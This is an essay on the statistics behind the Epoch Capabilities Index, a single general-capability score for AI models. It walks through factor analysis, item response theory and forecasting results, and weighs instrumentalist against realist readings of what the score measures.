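# Instrumentalist and realist readings of a general AI capability factor

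## How benchmark scores are reduced to one general capability number

AI developers and researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Different benchmarks cover competition mathematics, fixing bugs in real software, and graduate-level science questions. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, so a single number per model, called the general capability factor, can account for a large part of the differences in all the scores. The research group Epoch AI publishes a version of this number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which allows comparisons between models released years apart.

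Realists think the general capability number measures something the models have, as a thermometer measures temperature, while instrumentalists treat it as a convenient summary of a table of scores. Both use the same statistics, and much of their disagreement depends on the assumptions behind those statistics.

### Ways to summarise a table of scores

Take five invented models and four invented benchmarks, with scores in percent:

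| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 45 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 65 | 70 | 55 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 75 | 50 |

The scores mostly rise down every column, though D beats E on pictures and C beats D on science. A correlation measures how closely two columns move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. All six pairs of columns here have positive correlations, from 0.48 for science and pictures to 0.98 for mathematics and coding. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported the same kind of pattern in schoolchildren's marks, and psychologists have argued about its cause ever since.

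Principal component analysis compresses such a table by arithmetic alone. The analyst first rescales the columns so that each has the same average and the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the overall size of the weights held constant. This sum is the first principal component. For the invented table, the weights are 0.53 for mathematics, 0.54 for coding, 0.49 for science and 0.43 for pictures, and the component captures 86% of the variance, a measure of total spread. Further components, each uncorrelated with those before it, account for the other 14%, which is lost if the first component replaces each model's four scores with one.

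Even a table of random numbers has a first principal component. Analysts therefore often run a parallel analysis, in which they generate random data of the same shape and keep only the components that explain more variance than their counterparts in the random data.

The common factor model begins instead with a supposition about where scores come from. It gives each AI model a value on a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that the analyst infers from the scores. Writing θ for that value, a score on one benchmark is

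score = λθ + ε

where λ, the loading, expresses how strongly the benchmark depends on the latent variable, and ε is a part specific to that benchmark. The specific parts have no relation to one another. It follows that among AI models with the same θ, a high mathematics score gives no hint of a high coding score, because every correlation between benchmarks has to run through θ. It also follows that two benchmarks correlate at the product of their loadings. With all variables on a standard scale, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, 81% and 64% in this case.

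Data can contradict this assumption. If a single common factor lies behind four benchmarks, then splitting them into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations must give the same product for every split. In the invented table, the three possible splits give 0.47, 0.63 and 0.78. Five models are far too few to reject the assumption, but the example shows that a first component can capture 86% of the variance in a table that fits a single common factor badly.

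Both techniques need a complete or nearly complete table of scores, but real benchmark tables are missing most of theirs because few people run old models on new tests. Item response theory handles missing scores better. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it grew out of educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who took different exams of unequal difficulty. The theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from who answered which questions correctly, so a modest result on a hard exam can indicate more ability than a good result on an easy one.

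### Reflective and formative variables

Statisticians distinguish between reflective and formative models of variables like this. In a reflective model, the latent variable explains the scores, as a room's temperature explains the readings of several thermometers in it. The readings agree because they have a common cause, and removing one thermometer does not change the temperature. In a formative model, the scores make up the variable, as income and education make up socioeconomic status. Income and education need not rise together for the composite to be useful, and an analyst who drops education has defined a different variable.

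The common factor model and item response theory use reflective equations, which model each score as depending on a latent variable. A principal component is formative because it is a weighted sum of scores. But the form of an equation doesn't establish whether the latent variable exists. An analyst may use a reflective equation because it predicts missing scores well, without taking a view on whether anything in the AI models corresponds to θ.

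### The Epoch Capabilities Index, step by step

The index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks, treating each one roughly as an examiner would treat a single question with partial credit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint work of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, set out the method. Its core is one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

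C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. It is the link function, which converts the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. A different link function would space the scale differently. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Ho and colleagues chose the S shape because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability, except where a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for the model. They acknowledge that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, but they used one to find out whether the simplest version of the method would give informative results.

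A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply within a short stretch of the index but barely separates them outside it.

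Difficulty can also explain why a model scores differently on tests of the same subject. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which has an index value of 142, scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Under the equation, one capability value can produce both scores because the two tests have different difficulty values on the scale.

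Researchers estimate these difficulties using models that they have run on more than one benchmark. Suppose that every slope is 0.1 and that an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark. A new model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, which nobody has run the old model on. On the logistic curve, 73% means a capability 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, 88% means 20 points above, and 27% means 10 points below. The new model is therefore 10 points stronger than the old one, and the hard benchmark is 30 points more difficult than the easy one. The old model's capability is therefore 20 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which gives it an expected score of 12% on that benchmark.

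In a real fit the slopes are also unknown, so each benchmark needs results from several models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up. Others came from outside sources, where the software around the model often differed between runs. Ho and colleagues then estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The estimates are less reliable where results are lopsided. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so most scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overstates how difficult those benchmarks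 are.

#### Fixing the scale

The equation contains only the difference between C and D, so adding the same number to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero point or unit size. The 2025 paper sets both by giving WinoGrande, an older and easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales and shifts the raw values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

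As Epoch AI acknowledges, a value such as 150 therefore means nothing by itself. The scale has no maximum, and only the differences between models are informative. These differences can change later because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so a new benchmark result for one model can slightly shift the value of another that nobody has retested. Lee reported a value of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the value was 169 by November 2026.

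Uncertainty also varies widely along the scale. In a table Epoch AI compiled before its latest change of method, OpenAI's o1 had a value of 143, with a 90% interval about three points wide. A small model from April 2023, stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, had a value of 54, with an interval from 33 to 72.

#### The Bayesian fit of 2026

In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one but kept the same equation for the expected score. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change was meant to provide better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison between models. A least-squares fit finds one best value for each quantity. A Bayesian fit starts from a broad range of possible values and uses the scores to work out how plausible each one is, so every AI model ends up with a spread of plausible capabilities. Epoch AI publishes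 the mean of that spread and a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by choice, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The new fit also explicitly accounts for noise. Each benchmark has its own noise level, and the expected scatter shrinks as the expected score nears 0 or 100%. If a benchmark's results scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, they should scatter by 6 points around 90% and by 2 points around 99%. The index includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. The fit then uses all of that model's scores, including the extreme ones.

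Epoch AI moves scores of exactly 0 and exactly 100% to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting, because the distribution it uses for the noise does not allow them. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. They could because, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 69 points above the difficulty, while a score of 99% corresponds to one 46 points above. Fitting all of a model's scores together reduces this effect, but a perfect score still does not correspond to any finite capability on the curve.

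The change of method made little difference to the values for most purposes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that scores moved by about one point on average among models stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023. The change also added probabilities to the comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, where "more capable" means higher on this index, given this equation and these benchmarks.

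The same newsletter reports the highest value published by 11 November 2026, 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra beside it at the top of the index. Entering 174 into the equation gives an expected score of about 91% on WeirdML and above 99% on ARC-AGI. Neither benchmark would clearly separate Fable 5.2 from a stronger successor, so Epoch AI has to keep adding harder ones. The index used 41 benchmarks by the time of Epoch AI's *Overview*, three more than in the original paper.

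#### What the single number misses

A residual is the gap between a model's actual score on a test and the score its general factor predicts. Ho and colleagues found that the predicted scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. They had already used these scores in the fit, so the percentages measure how well one number summarizes known results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

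Some of the residuals follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general value predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Epoch AI now publishes separate values for some fields, which can differ from a model's overall value by several points. When Lee gave GPT-6 Astra's overall value as 166, its value was 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points below GPT-6 Astra overall but three points above it on software engineering.

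### How much one dimension accounts for

The ECI assumes a single dimension, so a good fit is only indirect evidence that the data have just one. Principal component analysis makes no such assumption, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies it to the raw scores behind the index. The analysis used benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models with results at several reasoning settings, it counted only the best one. It filled gaps in the table with estimates from the five most similar cases, after transforming the scores to stretch out differences between scores near 0 and 100%.

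The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and similar in size. Among the most heavily weighted benchmarks, they ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A parallel analysis found that the second component was on the borderline of significance and that the rest were consistent with noise. The second component has positive weights for tasks in which a model operates software over many steps, and negative weights for vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, which explains the paper's title. Missing scores were estimated from similar cases, and such estimates tend to follow the pattern in the known scores, so they may have made the data look more one-dimensional than a complete set of scores would.

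Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used a different design and found a larger figure. They took results for 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and applied principal axis factoring, a way of estimating the common factor model. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounts for at least 58% of the variance in each. Haznitrama and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for a general capability factor, and also as a weakness in current testing, because benchmarks that overlap this much provide partly redundant information.

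Epoch AI's figure of half and the newer study's 75% are not directly comparable because they measure different things. A principal component may include variance that belongs to a single benchmark, while a common factor includes only variance that benchmarks share. If ten benchmarks all correlated with one another at exactly 0.5, the first component would explain 55% of the variance and the common factor 50%. The choice of technique should therefore have lowered the factor analysis figure, so the gap more likely reflects the data. Epoch AI's table included video, computer operation and games, which have less in common than ten mainstream tests of language models. The mix of models also matters, because a sample ranging from very weak to very strong models contains more overall variation for a single dimension to capture than a sample of near equals. A different choice of benchmarks and models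 would produce a different percentage.

Both analyses nonetheless find one large dimension and no other of comparable size. Epoch AI's descriptions of its index support two readings of that dimension. It calls the index a composite metric, which suggests a formative variable, but elsewhere it compares the index to an IQ test and says the aim is to capture a broad underlying capability, which suggests a reflective one.

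Instrumentalists hold that the general capability factor is a tool justified only by its predictions. Realists hold that calling it a measurement means claiming that AI models have a trait that exists apart from the benchmarks and causes the scores, and that successful prediction alone does not show that such a trait exists.

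## The instrumentalist reading and its case from forecasting

Psychologists took the instrumentalist position on mental tests long before anyone built an AI benchmark, largely because they had practical decisions to make.

### Validity as successful prediction

The American psychologist J. P. Guilford spent the Second World War selecting aircrew for the US Army Air Forces. The Air Forces wanted to know which recruits would get through pilot training, so a test that predicted this was worth giving, whatever it measured. In 1946 Guilford wrote that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". Under this definition, a test's validity depends on what it is used to predict. The same test can be valid for choosing pilots, less valid for choosing navigators and useless for choosing mechanics.

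Anne Anastasi took the idea further in 1950. She dismissed as "pure speculation" any claim that a test measures something beyond its criterion, which is the outcome it is meant to predict. On her view, if the ECI predicts scores on new coding benchmarks, it is valid for predicting those scores, but nobody could check the further claim that it measures general capability.

Operationalism sounds similar, but it defines an ability as the score on a test. The best-known version is Edwin Boring's 1923 statement that intelligence is what intelligence tests test. If general capability is defined as the number Epoch AI computes, that number cannot be wrong, and Epoch AI measures a different ability whenever it adds a benchmark. An instrumentalist sees the added benchmark as a revision to a tool, which improves the tool if it then predicts better. An operationalist can also say that GPT-6 Astra really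 has the ability, because having it just means getting the score. Instrumentalists don't claim that the model has the ability, and they don't consider a score useful until it has predicted something other than itself.

Stephen Toulmin gave instrumentalism a general form in *The Philosophy of Science* (1953). He compared scientific theories to maps and scientific laws to rules for drawing inferences. Snell's law, for example, lets a physicist calculate how far light will bend on entering glass. It fails for some crystals, so physicists learn where it holds rather than call it false. The equation behind the ECI can be read the same way, as a rule for inferring unknown scores from known ones. Its users need to know which models and benchmarks it works for.

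In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. He thinks a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate. Unlike older instrumentalists, he reads statements about unobservable things literally. "GPT-5 has a capability of 150" can therefore be true or false, but a forecaster can use the index without deciding which. Empirical adequacy is a high standard because it covers every observable fact in the theory's scope, including scores that nobody has collected yet. The ECI does not meet it, because some models score well above or below their predicted values. People who use the index settle for predictions that are good enough for a particular purpose, which they have to state.

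### Revelle's argument, and a difficulty it creates

In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, a lecture for a lifetime award, the psychologist William Revelle (2024) argues that latent variables have distracted psychologists from making useful tests. He calls factors "convenient fictions", meaning that they are one way among several to organise a table of correlations. He ran the same analysis on 16 ability questions and on 19 body measurements from the US Air Force, and got similar results, with a general factor above narrower ones. Overall body size is a formative variable, meaning that it is a sum of the measurements, and nobody thinks it causes the length of a person's arms.

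Sums of this kind can predict well. Geneticists have added up the tiny effects of 1,271 unrelated DNA variants to get a score that accounts for 11% of the variation in years of education. Revelle points out that the geneticists do not assume a latent variable causes the variants.

He also shows that a scale that measures one thing more purely can be a worse predictor. One of his data sets has ten questions about everyday activities, which fall into two unrelated groups, stereotypically feminine and masculine. In scales made from one group, a single factor accounted for 69% to 79% of the variance, and the scales correlated with gender at 0.52 to 0.58. In scales that mixed the groups, a single factor accounted for at most 24% of the variance, yet the scales correlated with gender at 0.67 to 0.75. Heavily overlapping questions repeat the same information, so a tester who wants to predict an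 outcome does better with questions that each relate to it but hardly relate to one another.

This result makes Revelle hard to cite in defense of a general factor. In a larger study, he used personality questions to predict eight outcomes, including health, exercise, smoking and education. He fitted the predictions on 2,000 people and checked them on 2,000 others. Predictions from five broad scales correlated with self-rated health at 0.40, and those from 27 narrow scales at 0.46. For exercise the figures were 0.25 and 0.33, and for education 0.28 and 0.40. The narrow scales predicted all eight outcomes better, though they also used nearly twice as many questions. The 20 best single questions predicted exercise as well as the narrow scales did. So an instrumentalist may use a composite without believing in a trait behind it, but has to drop the composite when something narrower predicts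 better.

The psychologist Jane Loevinger argued in 1957 that a test built only to predict contributes no more to psychology than rules for boiling an egg contribute to chemistry. She was borrowing from the economist Jacob Marschak, who said that people need chemistry because they want to do "other and new things". Revelle answers that boiling an egg is sometimes more practically important than years of studying chemistry. That is a fair answer for decisions that recur in much the same form, such as hiring truck drivers. But forecasters of AI want to know about models that do not exist yet, which is closer to Marschak's "new things" than to a recurring decision.

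### The argument from forecasting

The strongest practical argument for a general capability scale has five steps:

1. A single benchmark separates the leading models for only a year or two before their scores approach the ceiling.
2. Forecasts of AI progress span many years.
3. A forecaster therefore needs a scale that outlives any one benchmark.
4. A scale with one number per model, built from many benchmarks, meets this need.
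5. The forecasts that it makes possible justify using it.

The claim about short-lived benchmarks is roughly right. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge from 2020. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and OpenAI's newer models then improved only slightly, to 88.7% and 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU was therefore informative about leading models for about three years, and Ho and colleagues find that most recent benchmarks have lasted one to two years.

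Composite scales can also stop covering older models. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until November 2026. Version 5 of that index re-scored only the newest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023, and Globaia switched to the ECI. For a forecaster, having old and new models on one scale matters more than the quality of any single test.

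The weakest step in the argument is the move from a long-lived scale to a scale with a single number per model. Other long-lived scales exist. METR, a research group that tests AI models, publishes a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers. It predicted a model's rating from its release date, then used that rating to predict scores on benchmarks for software engineering, hacking and AI research. A scale with two or three numbers per model could also outlive its benchmarks. The ECI's advantages are practical. Ho and colleagues stress that it is very cheap because it reuses existing results and needs no new tests or voters. One number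 per model is also easier to estimate when four-fifths of the table is empty.

The last step is instrumentalist because the argument includes no claim about a trait that the models have. Ho and colleagues defend their single number, which they admit is a simplification, in much the same way. Its rankings were consistent with expert opinion and its trends with earlier research, which gave them confidence that the approach is "useful".

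### The forecasts

To measure the speed of progress, Ho and colleagues took only models that were the most capable at their release and fitted a straight line to their capability values over time. The line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.09, to GPT-5, at 2.65. They extended the line three years to October 2028, where it reaches about 4.4.

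Few people have any idea what a model at 4.4 would be able to do, so they converted the scale into METR's time horizons. They fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models for which METR had published a horizon and checked it on the others. The result was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is the capability value and the horizon comes out in minutes. It gives about three hours for GPT-5. For October 2028 they forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

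The interval is wide because the conversion is exponential, so an error of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by about 45%. It should probably be wider still, because it seems to reflect only uncertainty about the growth rate. Growth rates of 0.45 and 0.67 a year end up 0.66 units apart after three years, which the formula converts to a factor of about 11. That is also roughly the ratio between the interval's endpoints, 2.6 and 30 weeks. The interval leaves out the chance that the conversion fails for horizons of several weeks, which are far longer than those of any model used to fit it. It also leaves out the chance that the trend changes, which Ho and colleagues say could happen if computing power grows more slowly or if AI systems speed up AI research.

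They also compared capability on the scale with the computation used in training, and estimated that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach a given capability. The estimate depends on three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. The central figure agrees broadly with earlier studies that used other methods, but the range is too wide for that agreement to be strong evidence.

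A third use is early warning. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, their method usually detected it within two to three months. When they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### How the forecasts have fared

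Ho and colleagues first tested their method retrospectively, by asking what it would have forecast in September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They chose that date as the hardest case for a straight-line forecast. The method's forecast for the following year was slightly too low.

Models released in 2026 provide a better test, because the paper's data stop on 17 November 2025. On the public scale, 0.84 of the paper's units correspond to 20 points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The table extends a line at that rate from GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a value of 150, and compares it with later models that set a new record. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI has refitted the index since the paper came out.

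| Model | Release | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.7 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.5 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.5 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.3 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 166.5 | 174 |

For ten months the line was never off by more than two and a half points, but it then underestimated Fable 5.2 by more than seven. Even at 0.67 units a year, the fastest rate in the paper's interval, the forecast for November is only about 170.

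Epoch AI made a newer forecast from data it collected on 1 September 2026. It fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on release, ending with Claude Fable 5, and found a rise of 14 points a year. To get a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model, it repeated the fit on 500 resampled versions of the index and added the usual scatter of models around the line. GPT-6 Astra was not in these data. Its first published value, 166, was close to the trend, which rose from 165 to 168 over September and October. For 12 November, the trend value was 168.0, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

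Fable 5.2's score of 174 is at the top of that range. Epoch AI had changed its fitting method in the meantime, and the typical shift of one point is enough to move the model across the boundary. A single result near the edge does not refute a 90% interval, and Globaia leaves open whether the November jump is a one-off. The direction of the errors is more informative, because the 2024 forecast was too low, and so was the line from GPT-5 for every model in the table except Gemini 3 Pro.

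Epoch AI computes the index with a fitting procedure, partly from benchmarks that did not exist when the forecast was made. A correct forecast of the index is therefore a prediction of that procedure's output rather than of something observed. This matters to an instrumentalist because, by van Fraassen's standard, only a forecast's implications for observable results count. The 17-week horizon is a forecast about something observable, but its target date is October 2028.

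### Useful for what, compared with what

How useful the index is depends on the task. Hong gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI, and none of the models met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. The index does not predict whether a model will meet that standard, so this result is not a failure of the index. But a manager deciding whether to give a model a task needs to know whether the result will be acceptable, and an index value of 174 cannot show that until someone has compared index values with results on similar work.

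The capability scale's usefulness also depends on the alternatives. Ho and colleagues compared it with single benchmarks as a predictor of time horizons, using R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a predictor accounts for. The scale had an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means that guessing the average for every model would have worked better. Six benchmarks beat the scale, including FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of the six had results for more than 13 of the models, about half as many as the scale covered, and a high R² is easy to get from so few cases. The scale's wider coverage is an advantage, and the comparison is good evidence for using it to estimate a time horizon that METR has not measured.

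For other tasks, the alternatives to the general index are stronger. Someone forecasting the 2028 time horizon can extrapolate from past horizons without using the index. Ho and colleagues accept that extrapolating from a benchmark's own results may work better where models have specialised. Anyone choosing between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 for programming would do better to use the separate software engineering values that Lee reported, since Fable 5.1 is ahead on those and behind on the general index. Revelle's finding about broad and narrow scales applies here too. This comparison does not show that the narrow values predict better in general, which would require tests on benchmarks left out of the fit.

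The choice of error measure matters as much as the choice of rival. If a forecaster predicts an index value of 168 and the model scores 174, the expected score on ARC-AGI changes by less than one percentage point, because both values are far above the benchmark's difficulty. On WeirdML it rises from 86% to 91%, and on a new benchmark with a difficulty of 175 and a slope of 0.1, it rises from 33% to 48%. How much a six-point miss matters therefore depends on the benchmark. Likewise, a false alarm rate of 38% may be tolerable for a researcher who will spend a week looking into each alarm, but hardly for a government that would halt a project.

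### What an instrumentalist has to give up

Consistent instrumentalists cannot say that one model really is more capable than another, only that the index predicts higher scores for it. They also cannot explain a model's success at a task by its high general capability, because they hold that the index summarises successes and does not cause them.

Epoch AI's own language is often less strict. According to its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, developers who optimise for particular benchmarks can cause the index to overestimate their models, and a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its field. "Overestimate" suggests a true value that differs from the index's estimate. An instrumentalist can usually restate such remarks as predictions that the optimised model will do worse on other tests than its value predicts, and that the specialised one will do better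 in its field. These restatements are clumsier, but a tester could check them. Whether an instrumentalist can also justify giving some benchmarks more weight than others is a separate dispute.

Instrumentalists sacrifice more when they make predictions outside the range of uses in which the index has succeeded. A realist can argue that a trait that causes good results on known tasks will also cause them on new ones, but an instrumentalist can rely only on the index's record of predictions. If the index has predicted scores on tests of mathematics, science and coding, that record supports using it for more tests of those kinds. It gives little support for using the index on tasks unlike any in the record, unless earlier predictions about equally unfamiliar tasks have also come true.

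The same limit applies to time, and it weakens the argument from forecasting. That argument starts from the need to forecast many years ahead, but the successful forecasts so far have covered about a year or less. Longer forecasts would have done badly. Ho and colleagues estimated growth before April 2024 at 0.35 units a year, or about 8 points on the public scale, roughly half the later rate. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 128 that month. A forecaster who extended that trend from there would have predicted a score of about 150 for the best model of November 2026, more than 20 points below Fable 5.2.

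## The realist reading and its objection to prediction as proof

Realists can accept every successful forecast and still deny that the index measures anything. For ten months, the release date of a record-setting AI model predicted its capability value to within two and a half points, even though a release date does not measure capability.

### Predicting and measuring

The psychologists Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh make the same point about IQ tests in *Validity and Truth*. IQ scores predict college grades, but psychologists give IQ tests to measure intelligence, not grades, which anyone can look up. If measuring something only meant correlating with it, every test would to some extent measure everything it correlates with, and all tests would be valid. Guilford accepted something close to this, but Borsboom and colleagues see it as a reason to look for another definition.

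They first concluded that the answer depends on the theory of measurement one chooses. On one theory, most psychological tests measure nothing, because people with different patterns of answers can get the same score. On another, every test automatically measures its own expected score, so no test can fail to measure something. Later, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, settled on a single definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correct forecasts may be evidence that the ECI meets both conditions, but they are not part of either.

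Judging a test by its predictions can favour the worse measure. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, highlights a 1997 result by Roger Millsap. Suppose that a general trait exists, and that one developer's models average 140 on it and another's average 150, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. On an unbiased but noisy test, the trait accounts for 80% of the variance in scores within each group. Because scores partly reflect chance, the best estimate of a model's trait lies between its score and its group's average. Two models with the same score therefore differ in their expected trait by 2 points if they come from different developers, and a single formula for predicting later performance will be wrong for at least one group. If the test overstated the second developer's models by 2.5 points, however, one formula would be right for both, so an analyst who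 required equal prediction for the two groups would choose the biased test.

Structural and predictive tests can also conflict on real benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applies one of each to the same data and finds that they give conflicting results for benchmarks of economically useful work.

### What using the model commits one to

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) gives the fullest statement of the realist position. It begins by separating three things that people call a latent variable. The formal latent variable is a symbol in an equation, such as θ in the common factor model or C in the equation behind the ECI. Theorems about it describe how scores would behave if they arose in a certain way, but do not establish whether any scores do. The operational latent variable is a number that an analyst computes from actual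 scores, such as the 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone with the scores and the fitting program can obtain it, so nothing about it is hidden. The real latent variable, if there is one, is a property that the AI models had before anyone tested them.

People usually call a number like 174 an estimate, but C is a letter in a formula and can't itself be estimated. Borsboom and colleagues argue that the number has to be an estimate of something in the world, and that anyone who uses the formula to estimate has therefore already assumed a real latent variable. That assumption may still be false. They also argue that a model's good fit does not show that the trait exists. Together, the two claims imply that people who measure with latent variables routinely assume more than the fit of their models can establish.

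They argue for the first claim by testing the alternatives. Operationalists hold that the latent variable is the computed number. If a test has three questions, a, b and c, an operationalist must say that a and b together define one variable while b and c define another, and so cannot state the hypothesis that all three questions measure the same thing. Adaptive testing, in which a computer gives each examinee different questions and places everyone on one scale, would make no sense either. The ECI also places old and new models on one scale, though testers have run them on largely different benchmarks, so an operationalist would have to treat their values as measures of different abilities. This argument succeeds against operationalism, but most defenders of the index are not operationalists.

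Instrumentalists regard the latent variable as a tool. Borsboom and colleagues object that this gives no reason to take the weights from latent variable theory, since equal or made-up weights would also summarise a table of scores. They argue that without a trait to estimate, no weighting has a principled advantage over any other. They add that an instrumentalist cannot explain why the predictions come true.

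Instrumentalists have a good answer to the complaint about weights. An analyst can compute several versions of an index from some benchmarks, use each to predict scores on benchmarks left out, and keep the version with the smallest errors. Borsboom and colleagues themselves describe something similar for socioeconomic status, where a researcher can weight income, education and neighbourhood by how well they predict health. An instrumentalist still can't claim that one set of weights is right for every purpose, since the best weights for predicting coding scores may predict biology scores poorly. Instrumentalists since Guilford have acknowledged this limit in tests. The complaint about explanation is harder to answer, and most instrumentalists accept going without an explanation.

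#### Being wrong about a value

Realists also argue from the possibility of error. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves a 28% chance that the ranking is wrong. Borsboom and colleagues ask what it could be wrong about if no true ranking exists. They quote the psychologist Samuel Messick, who wrote that "one must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist", meaning that only someone who believes there is a fact can worry about getting it wrong. The argument also applies to a Bayesian fit, because the analyst starts by spreading a total probability of 1 over the possible values and so treats it as certain that one of them is correct.

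This shows that there must be a fact, but the fact could be about scores. Suppose testers have run a model on 12 of the index's 41 benchmarks and want to estimate its average over all 41. Their estimate can be wrong, and running the other 29 would reveal the error, even though the average is only a sum of scores divided by 41. An instrumentalist can read the 72% in roughly the same way, as the chance that GPT-6 Astra would still be ahead if testers filled in both models' missing scores. Borsboom and colleagues leave room for such replies, since they say they have shown that realism is the natural interpretation of estimation and do not claim that it is the only one.

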